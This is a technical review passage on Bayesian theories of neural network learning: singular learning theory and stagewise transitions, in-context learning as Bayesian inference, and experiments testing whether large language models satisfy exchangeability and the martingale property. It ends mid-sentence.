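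The choice of starting weights limits this evidence. One set of runs started near a four-sided solution to make transitions easier to see, and another started at samples from the posterior for 100 examples. Neither reproduces ordinary random initialization, and the second set had a Bayesian distribution from the start.

### Stages in transformers and reinforcement learning

Several groups have looked for the same pattern in larger systems. Elliott and colleagues cite two 2025 studies, by Hoogland and colleagues and by Carroll and colleagues, in which the LLC rose during transitions in transformers trained on ordinary text or synthetic regression problems.

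Lee, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution*, used the theory to predict how one training example affects what a network learns about another. When a posterior moves between two regions, an example's influence should peak when the regions have equal weight, and it can change sign. They trained a deep linear network on a small set of animals and plants. The "dog" example helped the network learn about sparrows while the network was separating animals from plants, but interfered once the network began separating mammals from birds. Retraining without the dog example gave a similar pattern. In language models, the influence of structurally important tokens also changed around known stages of learning.

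These results confirm that influence varies over training, but not that a posterior causes the variation. Lee and colleagues also derived the linear network's pattern directly from the equations of gradient-based learning. They describe the Bayesian process as an idealization that supplies predictions to test.

Elliott and colleagues extend the theory to reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards. They replace log loss with regret, the gap between the agent's expected reward and the best achievable. Their posterior over weights is proportional to the prior times e^(−n × estimated regret). The free-energy result follows if, among other conditions, no episode can earn more than the best expected reward from its starting point.

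The test agent was a simulated mouse on an 11 × 11 grid. The cheese lay in the top-left corner in 40% of episodes and at a random position in the others. The mouse first learned to move up or left at random. Later it headed for the corner, collecting any cheese on the way, and finally it went straight to the cheese. Over 25 training runs, the average local learning coefficient (LLC) estimates in these three stages were 28, 126 and 329.

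The rise in complexity is clear, though Elliott and colleagues chose these settings because they produced both transitions most often. When they discounted future rewards less steeply, the middle stage never appeared. The exact timing of the transitions is also harder to predict than with log loss. Doubling every reward leaves the agent's best strategy unchanged but doubles the differences in regret, which changes the sample count at which the posterior switches unless the temperature changes too.

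### Grokking and the opposite direction

Grokking is a long delay between fitting the training data and predicting well on new data. Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues studied it in networks that add numbers modulo a prime p (*A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*, 2026). In 100 runs with p = 53, the LLC peaked after the networks had memorized the training examples, then fell as accuracy on unseen examples rose.

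In the polygon and mouse experiments, by contrast, better solutions had higher LLCs. The free-energy formula allows for both results, because the posterior can favor a more accurate solution despite its higher λ, and it favors the solution with the lower λ when two fit the training data equally well. A move that raised both loss and λ would count against the theory, so a change in LLC alone is weak evidence for it.

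Cullen and colleagues use singular learning theory to rank solutions for a fixed dataset, rather than treating training time as sample size. They attribute the timing of the move between solutions to the dynamics of SGD, and acknowledge that a complete theoretical link between the ranking and SGD is still missing.

The ranking isn't fully settled either. Cullen and colleagues derive formulas for λ in networks whose hidden units square their inputs. With p = 53 and 1,024 hidden units, the formula for an early memorizing solution, which treats the first layer as frozen, gives at most 27,136. The generic formula for a later, generalizing solution gives a higher value, 80,896. Cullen and colleagues note that this value falls if the trained network effectively uses fewer distinct units. The network would have to use fewer than 344 for the value to fall below 27,136. The evidence for the drop in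 their experiments is therefore the measured LLC, because the formulas don't predict the drop without a further assumption about how many units the network uses.

The experiments also show that degeneracy and flatness are different. After accuracy had levelled off, the LLC kept falling while the total curvature of the loss rose. This can happen if training removes the loss's dependence on some directions and makes it steeper in the others.

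### The problem of opposing staircases

Stepwise learning has a simpler explanation in deep linear networks. Levine describes a result by Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli for gradient flow, the limit of gradient descent with infinitely small steps. With two layers and suitable starting weights, the network learns each pattern in the data independently. If a is the strength learned so far and s is the pattern's full strength,

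τ · da/dt = 2a(s − a),

where τ sets the time scale. The learned strength stays near zero for a long time and then rises quickly to s. It reaches half of s at time (τ/2s) · ln((s − a₀)/a₀), where a₀ is its starting value.

With τ = 1 and a₀ = 0.001, a pattern of strength 1 reaches this point at time 3.5 and one of strength 0.5 reaches it at 6.2. If a₀ is 0.000001, the times become 6.9 and 13.1. The loss falls in steps as the network moves from simple solutions to complex ones, but the timing of the steps depends on the starting weights.

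This flow follows the gradient of the expected loss, which is equivalent to training with unlimited data. A posterior with unlimited data would already have concentrated on the final solution. The network still passes through stages, so stages in training aren't by themselves evidence of Bayesian transitions.

Levine lists as an open problem, called "opposing staircases", whether some Bayesian measure of complexity rises in steps as gradient flow lowers the loss in steps. The ordinary LLC isn't defined at these plateaus because they lie near saddle points, where the loss falls in some directions. The volume of nearby weights whose loss is at most slightly above the saddle's therefore doesn't shrink to zero as that margin shrinks. A saddle can also make the sampling estimate negative, since SGLD may reach a lower loss than it started with. Chen and colleagues obtained negative estimates at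 some highly degenerate points, even though a volume exponent can't be negative, and relied on the ranking of the estimates there.

One measure Levine suggests counts nearby weights whose loss is within ε of the saddle's, above or below. It already has a problem in the two-weight network with output abx. If the correct output is x and the loss is ½(1 − ab)², the origin is a saddle. Near it, the loss differs from the saddle's by about |ab|, so the volume shrinks like ε ln(1/ε) and the exponent is 1. At the solutions, where ab = 1, the exponent is 1/2, so the measure falls as the network learns, at least in this smallest case. It also can't exceed 1 at any saddle, because the weights with exactly the saddle's loss form a surface just one dimension smaller than the whole space. A staircase with many steps would therefore need a different measure.

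### Disputes over the theory's relevance

Critics object that the theorems describe infinite data, while modern networks often have more weights than training examples. At finite n, the learning coefficient can describe the posterior poorly. For example, the loss w⁴ + 0.001w² has a learning coefficient of 1/2, because the second term dominates very close to zero. But above a loss of about one millionth, the first term dominates, and the volume of parameters below a given loss shrinks with exponent 1/4. A posterior from 10,000 examples only distinguishes losses that differ by about 1/10,000 or more, so it behaves as if the learning coefficient were 1/4.

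The grokking task is an extreme case because p = 53 gives only 2,809 possible sums, far fewer than the generic λ of 80,896. An approximation that requires n to be much larger than λ therefore can't be taken literally here.

Chen and colleagues recognize the difficulty and treat the formula's accuracy at a given n as something to test. The formula worked for the switch near 600 examples, but they advise against drawing strong conclusions from the comparison at 400 or below. An LLC estimate could also remain useful where the exact exponent isn't, because it measures how the loss responds to finite changes in the parameters.

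Another objection is that the learning coefficient λ, the theory's measure of simplicity, depends on how the weights encode a function, and an engineer can change the encoding. Suppose a model has a single weight w, and w = 0 and w = 5 both fit the training distribution perfectly but behave differently elsewhere. If the loss is quadratic around each, both have λ = 1/2. If we set w = 5 + u³ and train u instead, the model can compute the same functions, but near w = 5 the loss is now proportional to u⁶, which gives λ = 1/6. With a million examples, the posterior then favours w = 5 by a factor of about 100, ignoring constants, even though the function at w = 5 is no simpler than before.

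The theorems explain how a posterior treats degenerate solutions, but not why the degenerate solutions of real networks should be good. That requires facts about particular architectures, and bounds relating degeneracy to program length provide only part of the explanation. The λ/n result also applies only to new data from the training distribution. As Levine notes, the theory does not ensure that the favoured solution behaves as intended rather than relying on a shortcut that fails outside that distribution, which matters for the alignment arguments built on the theory.

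The most direct challenge to the predictions about SGD is to ask what mechanism would draw it to singular points. Noise in training might explain a preference for broad valleys, but the theory also predicts a preference for special points, such as the origin, where the two lines of minima of the loss a²b² cross. If the likelihood is e^(−n·a²b²) and the prior is uniform on the square, then with a million examples both weights lie within 0.1 of zero in about 42% of posterior draws, compared with 1% of prior draws.

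Gradient flow, by contrast, keeps a² − b² constant on this loss, so a run that starts at (0.8, 0.5) ends at (0.62, 0), well away from the crossing. Only runs that start with a and b equal in size reach it. Noise can change this, as Larsson's analysis of Langevin motion suggests, but only if it persists once the network fits the data. In Hennick and De Baerdemacker's theory, SGD may also be unable to reach some degenerate regions in a reasonable time.

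Daniel Murfet, a mathematician who is among the theory's main proponents, co-wrote both the polygon and the mouse studies. Neither paper claims that SGD samples from the posterior. Elliott and colleagues call the precise relationship "an open challenge" and use the Bayesian process as a source of predictions to test in experiments. This answers the objection that the theory wrongly assumes SGD is a Bayesian learner, but it also means that the predictions have to be justified by experiment. So far, the experiments support a general tendency towards lower loss and higher complexity better than they support posterior odds.

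A better test would be to train many randomly initialized copies of the polygon network on 400 examples and many on 1,000, then count how often each group ends at a pentagon or a hexagon. The proportions should change sharply between 600 and 700 examples if SGD follows the posterior, but could stay much the same if the starting weights and barriers determine the outcome.

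## Why minimizing prediction loss produces Bayesian in-context learning

The weight-posterior and function-posterior claims depend on how often training reaches each solution, but the in-context claim depends only on how well one trained network predicts. If the training sequences come from many different tasks, a network with the lowest possible log loss must predict as a Bayesian would, whatever procedure found its weights.

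### The log-loss argument

Suppose a generator produces each training sequence by drawing a task θ from a distribution P(θ), then drawing symbols x₁, x₂, … from that task. In the coin example, θ is the coin's bias. The network receives the symbols so far, but not θ, and assigns a probability Q to each possible next symbol.

Because θ is hidden, the next symbol follows the distribution

Q_B(x | x₁…xₜ) = Σ_θ P(θ | x₁…xₜ) · P(x | θ, x₁…xₜ).

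This is the posterior predictive over tasks. Averaging the network's loss, −log Q, over this distribution gives

expected loss of Q = expected loss of Q_B + KL(Q_B ‖ Q).

The KL divergence is zero if Q equals the posterior predictive Q_B and positive otherwise, so Q_B has the lowest expected loss. Any other predictor's excess loss is its KL divergence from Q_B, averaged over the sequences that the tasks generate. *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies* (Ortega, Wang and colleagues, 2019) derives this optimum, and Feder and Urbanke use the excess-loss formula to measure how far a trained transformer is from it.

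The network can learn these forecasts without explicitly computing a posterior, because the training data already contain the right frequencies. With the two coins of bias 0.5 and 0.9, about 84% of the training sequences that begin with three heads continue with a fourth, which matches the posterior predictive probability of heads.

The argument also shows that, over a sequence of any length, the posterior predictive's total loss is at most log₂(1/P(θ)) bits higher than that of a forecaster who knows the task θ. For a task with prior probability 1/1,000, the limit is about 10 bits in total, so the average excess per symbol shrinks towards zero as the sequence gets longer.

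The derivation doesn't use gradients, noise or starting weights, so a network found by random search would give the same forecasts if it reached the same minimum loss. The earlier evidence about optimizers and equilibrium therefore matters here only if those factors affect how low the loss gets, or how the network behaves on sequences that almost never appear in training.

### A coin of unknown bias

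Suppose every bias between 0 and 1 is equally likely. After 7 heads in 10 tosses, the posterior density of the bias p is proportional to p⁷(1−p)³. The forecast for the next toss is the average of p under this density:

∫ p⁸(1−p)³ dp / ∫ p⁷(1−p)³ dp = 8/12 ≈ 0.67.

In general, the predicted probability of heads is (heads + 1)/(tosses + 2). Using the raw frequency of 0.7 instead would add only about 0.004 bits of loss on average on the eleventh toss. But after a single head, the raw frequency is 100%, and the loss is infinite if the next toss is tails, which happens a third of the time. Minimizing the loss therefore favours adding the 1 and 2, although nobody programs them in.

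Ortega and colleagues trained an LSTM with 20 cells on 100,000 sequences of ten coin tosses. Its memory states formed a grid much like the states of a program that counts heads and tails, where heads then tails leads to the same state as tails then heads. This suggests that the network had learned to count them. They add that training from different starting weights can produce different internal states, so networks that make the same predictions may work differently inside.

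### When the premises fail

The argument applies to a trained network if the network has enough capacity to represent the posterior predictive, training comes close to the minimum loss, and the test sequences resemble the training sequences.

Suppose a network's limited capacity lets it use only the latest toss of a coin with uniformly distributed bias. Its best forecast is still Bayesian but conditions on that toss alone, giving heads a probability of 2/3 after heads and 1/3 after tails. If 7 of 10 tosses were heads but the last was tails, it gives heads a probability of 1/3, while the posterior predictive given all ten tosses is 2/3. Its expected loss on the next toss is then a third of a bit higher than that of the full posterior predictive.

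Feder and Urbanke found something similar with a harder source. Each of its 16 symbols stands for a pair of values that change independently of each other. The table that matches pairs to symbols changes with every sequence, so the network has to infer it from the sequence. The extra loss below is measured after 1,024 symbols, relative to a forecaster with full knowledge of the source.

| Predictor | Extra loss (bits per symbol) |
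| --- | --- |
| Bayesian that knows symbols stand for pairs | 0.038 |
| Bayesian that ignores the pairs | 0.124 |
| Two-layer transformers (two runs) | 0.134 and 0.143 |
| Eight-layer transformers (two runs) | 0.040 and 0.040 |

The two-layer transformers did slightly worse than a Bayesian predictor whose prior was too broad. The eight-layer ones came close to the optimum, but they also had more training, so their better performance could be due to greater capacity, more training, or both.

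A network whose predictions are nearly optimal on average can still make large errors in rare contexts, such as the ten straight tails in the earlier example. With an average excess loss of 0.001 bits, its predictions can diverge from the optimal ones by up to 1,000 bits on average over contexts that make up a millionth of the data, a bound too loose to constrain its predictions there in practice.

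Suppose a network trained on coins with biases 0.5 and 0.9 must predict tosses of a coin with bias 0.3. A Bayesian with the training prior soon becomes almost certain that the bias is 0.5, and then loses 0.12 bits per toss indefinitely compared with a forecaster who knows the true bias. The log-loss argument doesn't guarantee that the network will make this mistake. Fewer than one in ten billion training sequences of 256 tosses have 30% heads or less, so the training loss hardly constrains the network's forecasts on such sequences.

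Sometimes the network makes the same mistake as a Bayesian predictor. Feder and Urbanke trained transformers on a source with 64 symbols that stand for pairs, this time with a fixed table, and then permuted the symbols at test time. After 1,024 symbols in one setting, the exact Bayesian predictor was losing 2.299 bits per symbol more than a forecaster who knew the new source, and the transformer was losing 2.309 more.

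Other tests outside the training distribution are harder to interpret. Chaudhry and Gadkari (2026), in *Implicit Statistical Inference in Transformers*, trained small transformers to decide which of two clouds of points a new point came from. The correlation between the output and the exact log-likelihood ratio fell from 0.86 to 0.57 when the clouds lay much farther from the origin than in training. But the exact ratio uses each task's true parameters, so the output of a Bayesian with the training prior might also have correlated less with it. The drop therefore doesn't show that the network stopped being Bayesian.

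Longer sequences are also outside the training distribution. The LSTM trained on ten tosses never had to predict an eleventh, so the argument doesn't guarantee that it would give heads a probability of 8/12 after 7 heads in 10 tosses. Ortega and colleagues warn that accuracy on longer sequences depends on how well the network generalizes.

### Language models and prior-data fitted networks

Xie, Raghunathan and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, apply this reasoning to language models. They treat the training text as a mixture of hidden Markov models, each representing a concept. A hidden Markov model has an unseen state that changes at random and produces a visible symbol at each step. To predict the next word well, a network has to infer the concept from the preceding text, and it can use the examples in a prompt in the same way.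 Elmoznino, Marty and colleagues (2024), in *In-context learning and Occam's razor*, note that the hidden variable a network infers can be anything from a writing style to the parameters of a regression problem.

The theory explains how a network trained only to continue text could learn from examples. But its guarantees are asymptotic, so they don't establish how accurate the inference is after five examples. They also hold only for text generated by such a mixture, which may describe real documents poorly.

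Müller and colleagues turned the idea into a practical method in 2022. The user writes a program that generates artificial datasets from a chosen prior, then trains a transformer to predict missing labels in them. Given a real dataset as input, the transformer returns an approximate posterior predictive without further training. *Bayesian Wind Tunnels for Model Selection* (Dalal, Misra and Parekh, 2026) notes that work on these prior-data fitted networks mainly evaluates predictive accuracy, so that work doesn't directly measure how close the predictions are to the exact Bayesian ones.

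*Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* (2025) cites experiments in which trained networks reached Bayes-optimal prediction even when the source changed partway through a sequence and the network had to infer where the change occurred.

### Bayesian wind tunnels

A "Bayesian wind tunnel" is a task with an exactly computable posterior and too many possible rules for a network to memorize. One task in *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention* uses a new one-to-one matching between inputs and outputs for every sequence. With 16 symbols, there are about 2 × 10¹³ matchings. After k pairs, the remaining 16 − k outputs are equally likely for a new input, so the correct uncertainty (entropy) is log₂(16 − k) bits. It starts at 4 bits and is still 3.7 after three pairs. In another task, the network must keep updating its forecasts for a hidden Markov model whose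 parameters appear at the start of the sequence.

Dalal and colleagues added uncertainty about the type of rule. A sequence might follow an arbitrary matching or a rotation, which adds the same number to every input and wraps round at 16. If the two types are equally likely beforehand, seeing three pairs that fit a rotation raises its odds to 210 to 1, because three pairs from an arbitrary matching would rarely fit a rotation by chance. Uncertainty about the next output then falls to 0.056 bits.

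When the symbols were integers, the entropy of a 2.8-million-parameter transformer's forecasts was off by 0.12 bits on average. For rules that swap symbols in pairs, the error was 0.01 bits. Different forecasts can have the same entropy, as a forecast of 84% heads and one of 84% tails do. Dalal and colleagues therefore also calculated the probability that the network's forecasts implied for each type of rule. When the alternatives were swaps in pairs and cycles of three, this probability was off by less than 0.001 on average.

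Networks failed at the rotation task when the symbols received new labels in every sequence, even though a header at the start gave their order. The average entropy error rose to 1.28 bits, compared with 0.009 bits when the labels stayed the same throughout training. On tasks that require arithmetic, the failure persisted in networks of up to 316 million parameters. A network trained only to look up symbols in the header reached 100% accuracy, whereas one that also had to do the arithmetic reached 18.6%, compared with 6.25% by chance. This looks more like a failure of training than a lack of parameters, although the experiments don't prove that these networks can represent the correct solution.

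Feder and Urbanke tested whether the exact Bayesian calculation also predicts details of a network's behaviour. In one of their data sources, the symbols that tend to follow one symbol give information about what follows the others, so a Bayesian predictor can make a useful forecast even when the current symbol has just appeared for the first time. Eight-layer transformers came within 0.015 bits of the Bayesian predictor's loss in every setting tested. In one of these settings, the transformer's loss was 0.012 bits higher than the Bayesian predictor's, compared with 0.211 bits higher for a simpler predictor based only on symbol counts.

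They also measured how much a predictor gains from the order of the symbols, beyond how often each one occurs. At one point the exact Bayesian predictor gained 0.262 bits and the transformer 0.263, with a standard error of about 0.03. When the order carried no information, using it made both predictors slightly worse. These results are stronger evidence of approximate Bayesian inference than a low average loss, because a network could have a low loss without matching the Bayesian predictor on these measurements. But the sources were artificial, with at most 64 symbols, and no network had more than 26 million parameters.

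### When training stops short of the optimum

Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023, *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*) found a systematic departure from the Bayesian optimum. Each task was a linear function of eight numbers, and the network had to predict the function's noisy output from up to 16 examples. They drew a fixed set of tasks from a Gaussian distribution and trained the network only on those, with new examples in every sequence.

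The memorizing predictor is Bayesian, with a prior that gives equal weight to each training task and none to any other. Ridge regression is also Bayesian, but its prior is the Gaussian distribution from which the training tasks were drawn, so it works on new tasks too. Training minimized squared error, for which the best forecast is the posterior mean. Because the memorizing predictor's prior matches the training tasks, it has the lowest possible training loss.

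Suppose each task has a single coefficient, its slope, and the only training tasks have slopes 1 and 2. The noise variance is 0.25, and ten examples at x = 1 have targets that average 1.3. The memorizing predictor assigns slope 1 about 3,000 times the probability of slope 2 and predicts 1.00 at x = 1. Ridge regression predicts 13/10.25 = 1.27, which is much better if the true slope is 1.3.

With up to about 64 training tasks, the transformer closely matched the memorizing predictor. With more tasks, it moved towards ridge regression, even though this meant a higher training loss than the memorizing predictor's. Additional training made the transformer less like ridge regression up to a threshold between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks, and more like it above that threshold.

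Raventós and colleagues tested some simple explanations. A smaller transformer had a threshold between 2,048 and 4,096 tasks, and four times as much training didn't change it. Blurring the memorizing predictor's prior, as if the network remembered each task imprecisely, didn't reproduce the transformer's performance on new tasks. A penalty on large weights lowered the threshold, while adding capacity to small transformers raised it.

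Their title calls this behaviour non-Bayesian, which is correct if the prior contains only the training tasks, but ridge regression is Bayesian under the Gaussian prior. The claim that a network does Bayesian inference in context is therefore incomplete without a stated prior, and the prior that fits the network's behaviour may be broader than its training data. The behaviour doesn't contradict the log-loss argument, because the network hadn't reached the minimum loss.

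### Memorizing and generalizing predictors

Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, explain this departure as a trade-off between loss and complexity. They model the network's forecast as a weighted average of a memorizing predictor and a generalizing one, such as ridge regression. After N training steps, the log odds of the weights are

ln(odds for memorizing) = γ · N^(1−α) · ΔL − ΔC.

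Here ΔL is how much lower the memorizing predictor's average training loss is, and ΔC is its extra complexity penalty. Wurgaft and colleagues estimate complexity by compressing each predictor's code and data, then raise that estimate to a power β to get the penalty. They fit the constants α, β and γ to the network's behaviour. The memorizing predictor must store every task, so its penalty grows with the number of tasks.

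Early in training, the complexity term dominates and the network generalizes. Later, the loss term can overtake it, and the network switches to memorizing. The odds are even at

N* = (ΔC / (γ · ΔL))^(1/(1−α)).

If α is 0.5, doubling the complexity penalty makes the switch take four times as long. More tasks also make the two predictors' forecasts more alike, which lowers ΔL and delays the switch further. With enough tasks, the switch may never happen in any feasible training run.

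Wurgaft and colleagues tested the formula on regression, classification and drawing balls from urns. With just three constants fitted in each setting, it explained an average of 97% of the variance in the regression forecasts and matched 92% of the classifications. For the urns, the rank correlation was 0.97. The formula also predicted roughly when networks would switch from generalizing to memorizing. This strongly supports the trade-off, but only in settings where two predictors account for most of the behaviour.

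The formula gives evidence less weight than exact Bayesian updating does, because its loss term grows as N^(1−α) instead of in proportion to N. This is equivalent to a tempered posterior whose temperature rises as N^α, so with α = 0.5, a hundred times as much training makes the temperature ten times higher. The formula's weights describe how one network mixes strategies, not how often training runs end at each strategy, so the good fit doesn't support the function-posterior claim.

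Wurgaft and colleagues dispute the claim by Raventós and colleagues that, above the threshold, more training only brings the network closer to the generalizing predictor. In the urn task, they found that networks drifted slowly towards memorizing even with many tasks. The two findings could both be right, because Wurgaft and colleagues measure relative distance. Suppose the distance to the generalizing predictor falls from 0.4 to 0.3 and the distance to the memorizing one falls from 0.6 to 0.45. The network is now closer to the generalizing predictor, but the difference between the two distances has shrunk from 0.2 to 0.15. Checking whether this explains the disagreement would require comparing both measures on the same networks.

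### In-context learning as gradient descent

A rival account describes in-context learning as an optimization algorithm that runs inside the network. Von Oswald and colleagues showed in 2023 that a simplified attention layer can carry out one step of gradient descent on the examples in its input. For a single coefficient that starts at zero, the step gives

slope = η · Σ xᵢyᵢ,

where η is the learning rate. The layer multiplies each example's input by its target and adds up the results. The network's stored weights don't change, since the new slope exists only in its internal activity.

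In the ten-example regression above, this step gives the ridge forecast of 1.27 if η is 1/10.25. Here the gradient-descent and Bayesian accounts are compatible, because gradient descent computes the posterior mean. But the right η depends on the examples. With a single example at x = 1 and target 1.3, ridge regression gives 1.04, while a step with the same η gives 0.13. To match the Bayesian forecast for every number of examples, a network needs a more flexible algorithm than a step with fixed η.

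The accounts conflict if the prior allows only slopes 1 and 2, because the Bayesian forecast is then 1.00 while the gradient step still gives 1.27. Transformers that Raventós and colleagues trained on few tasks behaved like the memorizing predictor, so a fixed gradient step that ignores the training tasks can't explain this behavior. A more complex algorithm that uses the stored tasks still could.

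Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, prove more generally that adding text to the input has the same effect on a transformer layer's output as a small change to its weights, and that a series of such changes can be written as gradient steps. This holds for any prompt, even in an untrained network. They acknowledge that any series of additive changes can be written this way by choosing a suitable loss for each step. The general result is therefore not evidence that the network is minimizing a useful loss. Their calculation for simplified attention is more informative, because with suitable weights the steps minimize ordinary squared error on the examples.

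*Understanding Emergent In-Context Learning from a Kernel Regression Perspective* (Han, Wang and colleagues, 2023) proposes an alternative to gradient descent, in which the network averages the labels of the examples, giving more weight to those most similar to the new input. Chaudhry and Gadkari compared a standard version of this method with their transformers and found only a weak correlation. In one of their tasks, the two groups of points had the same centre and differed only in spread. The transformer classified 83.0% of new points correctly, compared with 84.0% for an ideal classifier that knew both spreads. It ranked the points almost perfectly by how likely they were to belong to each group, but its log-odds weren't linearly related to the exact values. Its accuracy therefore doesn't establish that its probabilities were Bayesian.

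The prior determines which algorithm can reach the Bayesian optimum. In *When Does Depth Matter For In-Context Learning?*, Raj and Reddy (2026) studied regression in transformers with simplified attention and a fixed limit on how much information the examples can share. They show that one layer can do as well as many for a Gaussian prior. Several layers do better for a tree-shaped prior, because the network can first identify the main branch and then extract the information it needs to choose among the smaller ones. Trained transformers matched these predictions quantitatively.

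## Tests of Bayesian updating in large language models

Researchers have compared small transformers' forecasts with exact Bayesian ones, but they can't do the same for a large language model's forecasts of ordinary text because nobody knows the prior behind them. They can still test whether the model's forecasts follow certain rules that hold for Bayesian forecasts under any prior.

### Exchangeability and the martingale property

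A forecaster treats a sequence as exchangeable if reordering the outcomes never changes the probability they assign to the sequence. For coin tosses, heads-heads-tails and tails-heads-heads must be equally probable. By de Finetti's theorem, anyone who treats an endless sequence of tosses this way predicts like a Bayesian who has a prior over the coin's bias and regards the tosses as independent given that bias.

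Exchangeability implies the martingale property, which requires the forecast for the next outcome to equal the forecast for any later one:

p(xₙ₊₁ = z | x₁…xₙ) = p(xₙ₊ₖ = z | x₁…xₙ) for every k.

The two sides are equal because swapping outcome n + 1 with outcome n + k only reorders the sequence. To compute the right-hand side, a forecaster can imagine the outcomes in between, update on each possibility and average the resulting forecasts. Imagined data contain no new information, so on average they shouldn't move the forecast.

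Suppose a coin lands heads twice in three tosses and every bias was equally likely beforehand. The forecast for heads is (2 + 1)/(3 + 2) = 0.6. An imagined fourth toss of heads would raise it to 4/6, and tails would lower it to 3/6. The average is 0.6 × 4/6 + 0.4 × 3/6 = 0.6, which matches the original forecast, as Bayesian updating requires. If a model instead moved to 0.7 after imagined heads and stayed at 0.6 after imagined tails, its average forecast would rise to 0.66 without another real toss.

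A forecaster can have the martingale property without being a sensible Bayesian. One that always gives heads a probability of 0.6 has the property but never learns. One that moves its forecast a tenth of the way towards each new outcome also has it, but isn't exchangeable, because the probability it gives a sequence depends on the order of the outcomes. Starting from 0.5, it gives heads-heads-tails a probability of 0.1114 and tails-heads-heads 0.1136.

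### The experiments of Falck, Wang and Holmes

Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, tested whether Llama 2, Mistral, GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 satisfy the martingale property. They gave each model a series of observations, told it that these were independent draws from one distribution, and let it generate more. They then compared the first half of each generated sequence with the second half, and checked whether later changes were correlated with earlier values. To find the range of results to expect by chance, they ran a Bayesian model with a broad prior through the same procedure.

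The coin experiments used biases of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7. When the models saw 50 tosses and generated 25, most stayed within the expected range, but GPT-4 fell outside it for two of the three biases. More models drifted when they generated 100 tosses. In a longer test, Llama 2 and Mistral saw 100 tosses and generated 1,000, and the share of ones kept rising.

Numbers drawn from a normal distribution were harder for the models. With a mean of −1 and a known variance of 1, every model except GPT-3.5 clearly failed, even on short sequences. The numbers GPT-3.5 generated had a variance of only 0.71, whereas a Bayesian's would have a variance above 1, because uncertainty about the mean adds to the known variance. When the mean was 0, the models often passed on short sequences.

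The third experiment used patient records written in natural language. Each record stated whether the patient had a fever and whether they had a new disease, which was more common among those with a fever. The two models tested, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, deviated from the Bayesian reference on short sequences.

Falck and colleagues also measured the models' uncertainty by estimating the coin's bias from each of many generated continuations and recording how widely the estimates varied. For a Bayesian, this spread roughly halves when the number of observed tosses quadruples. It shrank more slowly for Llama 2 and GPT-3.5. GPT-3.5 was also too certain after few tosses. An unusual prior can't easily explain this combination, because a prior concentrated near the true bias would keep the spread narrow after many tosses as well as after few. The largest GPT-3 model and Mistral came closer to the Bayesian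 rate without matching it.

These results refute the claim that the tested models were exact Bayesians about data they treated as exchangeable. The failures on long sequences are weaker evidence against approximate Bayesian inference, because small errors accumulate. A model that errs on 1% of steps will make at least one error in 22% of 25-step sequences and 63% of 100-step sequences. Falck and colleagues anticipated this, so they concentrated on short sequences and removed outliers. The short-sequence failures on the bell curve and the patient records are therefore harder to dismiss.

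### Newer models

The models in the earlier tests date from 2020 to 2023. In *From Drift to Coherence*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran a related test on Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-3-7B. They asked a model the same multiple-choice question repeatedly, with its previous answers in context, and read the probability of each option directly from the model.

In Kim and colleagues' tests, the average forecast drifted over roughly the first five answers and then settled. Falck and colleagues had found little drift at first and more later when they tested models on coins. The difference may arise because Falck and colleagues' models began with at least 20 observations, while Kim and colleagues' began with none. Giving the model five of its own independently drawn answers at the start removed most of the early drift.

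A model's answers can settle on a stable average that differs from its original belief. On a set of common-sense questions, Llama was 78% accurate when asked directly but 50% accurate when Kim and colleagues pooled its repeated answers. Adding the five starting answers brought accuracy back to 78%. A stable average is also only one consequence of the martingale property.

Other recent tests measure whether models change their beliefs by the right amount when they receive evidence. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) reports that larger and more capable pre-trained models update more consistently with the theorem. Results also depend on how researchers measure a belief. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) found that in the early rounds of strategic games, models' internal beliefs followed Bayesian updates more closely than the beliefs they stated in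 words. It measures the correlation between actual and correct updates, so a model that always updated its beliefs half as far as it should would still get a perfect score.

*From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) tested models that choose experiments and update on the results. After only a few experiments, their probabilities differed substantially from those of an exact Bayesian with the same evidence, and using them lowered success rates by at least 30%. When the models could reason before answering, the gap shrank considerably in a version of twenty questions, and Gemma-4-31B-it stayed mostly consistent for up to ten experiments. The written reasoning generally applied Bayes' rule correctly but made numerical errors. This shows that a model can do a Bayesian calculation in writing, whereas the in-context claim is that its next-word prediction is already Bayesian without one.

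### Why order can matter to a Bayesian

One reply to Falck and colleagues is that text isn't exchangeable. Reordering the words of a sentence usually destroys its meaning, so if a model is Bayesian about text, its predictions should depend on order. They might depend on order even for coin tosses, because a list of "random" tosses on a web page may be made up.

Suppose a Bayesian is 99% sure that a list comes from a coin of unknown bias, and gives the other 1% to a person who switches between heads and tails 90% of the time. After HTHTHTHT, the probability that a person wrote the list rises to 60%, and the forecast for heads is 0.74. After HHHHTTTT, which has the same number of heads, the forecast is 0.50. This Bayesian would also fail the martingale test, since someone who has just switched to heads will probably switch back. For sources of this kind, Aswadi and colleagues use a weaker condition,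 Markov exchangeability, which requires equal probability only for sequences that start with the same symbol and contain the same number of each transition, such as heads to tails.

This reply shows that failing the test doesn't rule out every kind of Bayesian, but it doesn't explain the particular failures very well. The prompts stated that the draws were independent, and a habit of alternating wouldn't produce a rising share of ones over 1,000 tosses. Falck and colleagues add that the theory of in-context learning by Xie and colleagues doesn't assume exchangeability but still relies on conditions that make the examples in a prompt behave almost as if they were exchangeable.

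The claim that language models do Bayesian inference in context is empty if the prior can be anything. Multiplying any language model's next-word probabilities together gives a probability for every possible text, and each forecast is that distribution conditioned on the words so far. With an unrestricted prior, every language model is therefore Bayesian, including one that predicts terribly. Defenders of the claim have to specify a prior whose predictions the model could fail to match.

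### What order sensitivity costs

Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, a preprint that they have since revised, accept that language models aren't exactly exchangeable. They ask how much log loss this costs. For data whose order shouldn't matter, they split a model's average excess loss into two parts:

average loss of one ordering = loss of the averaged forecast + cost of using one ordering,

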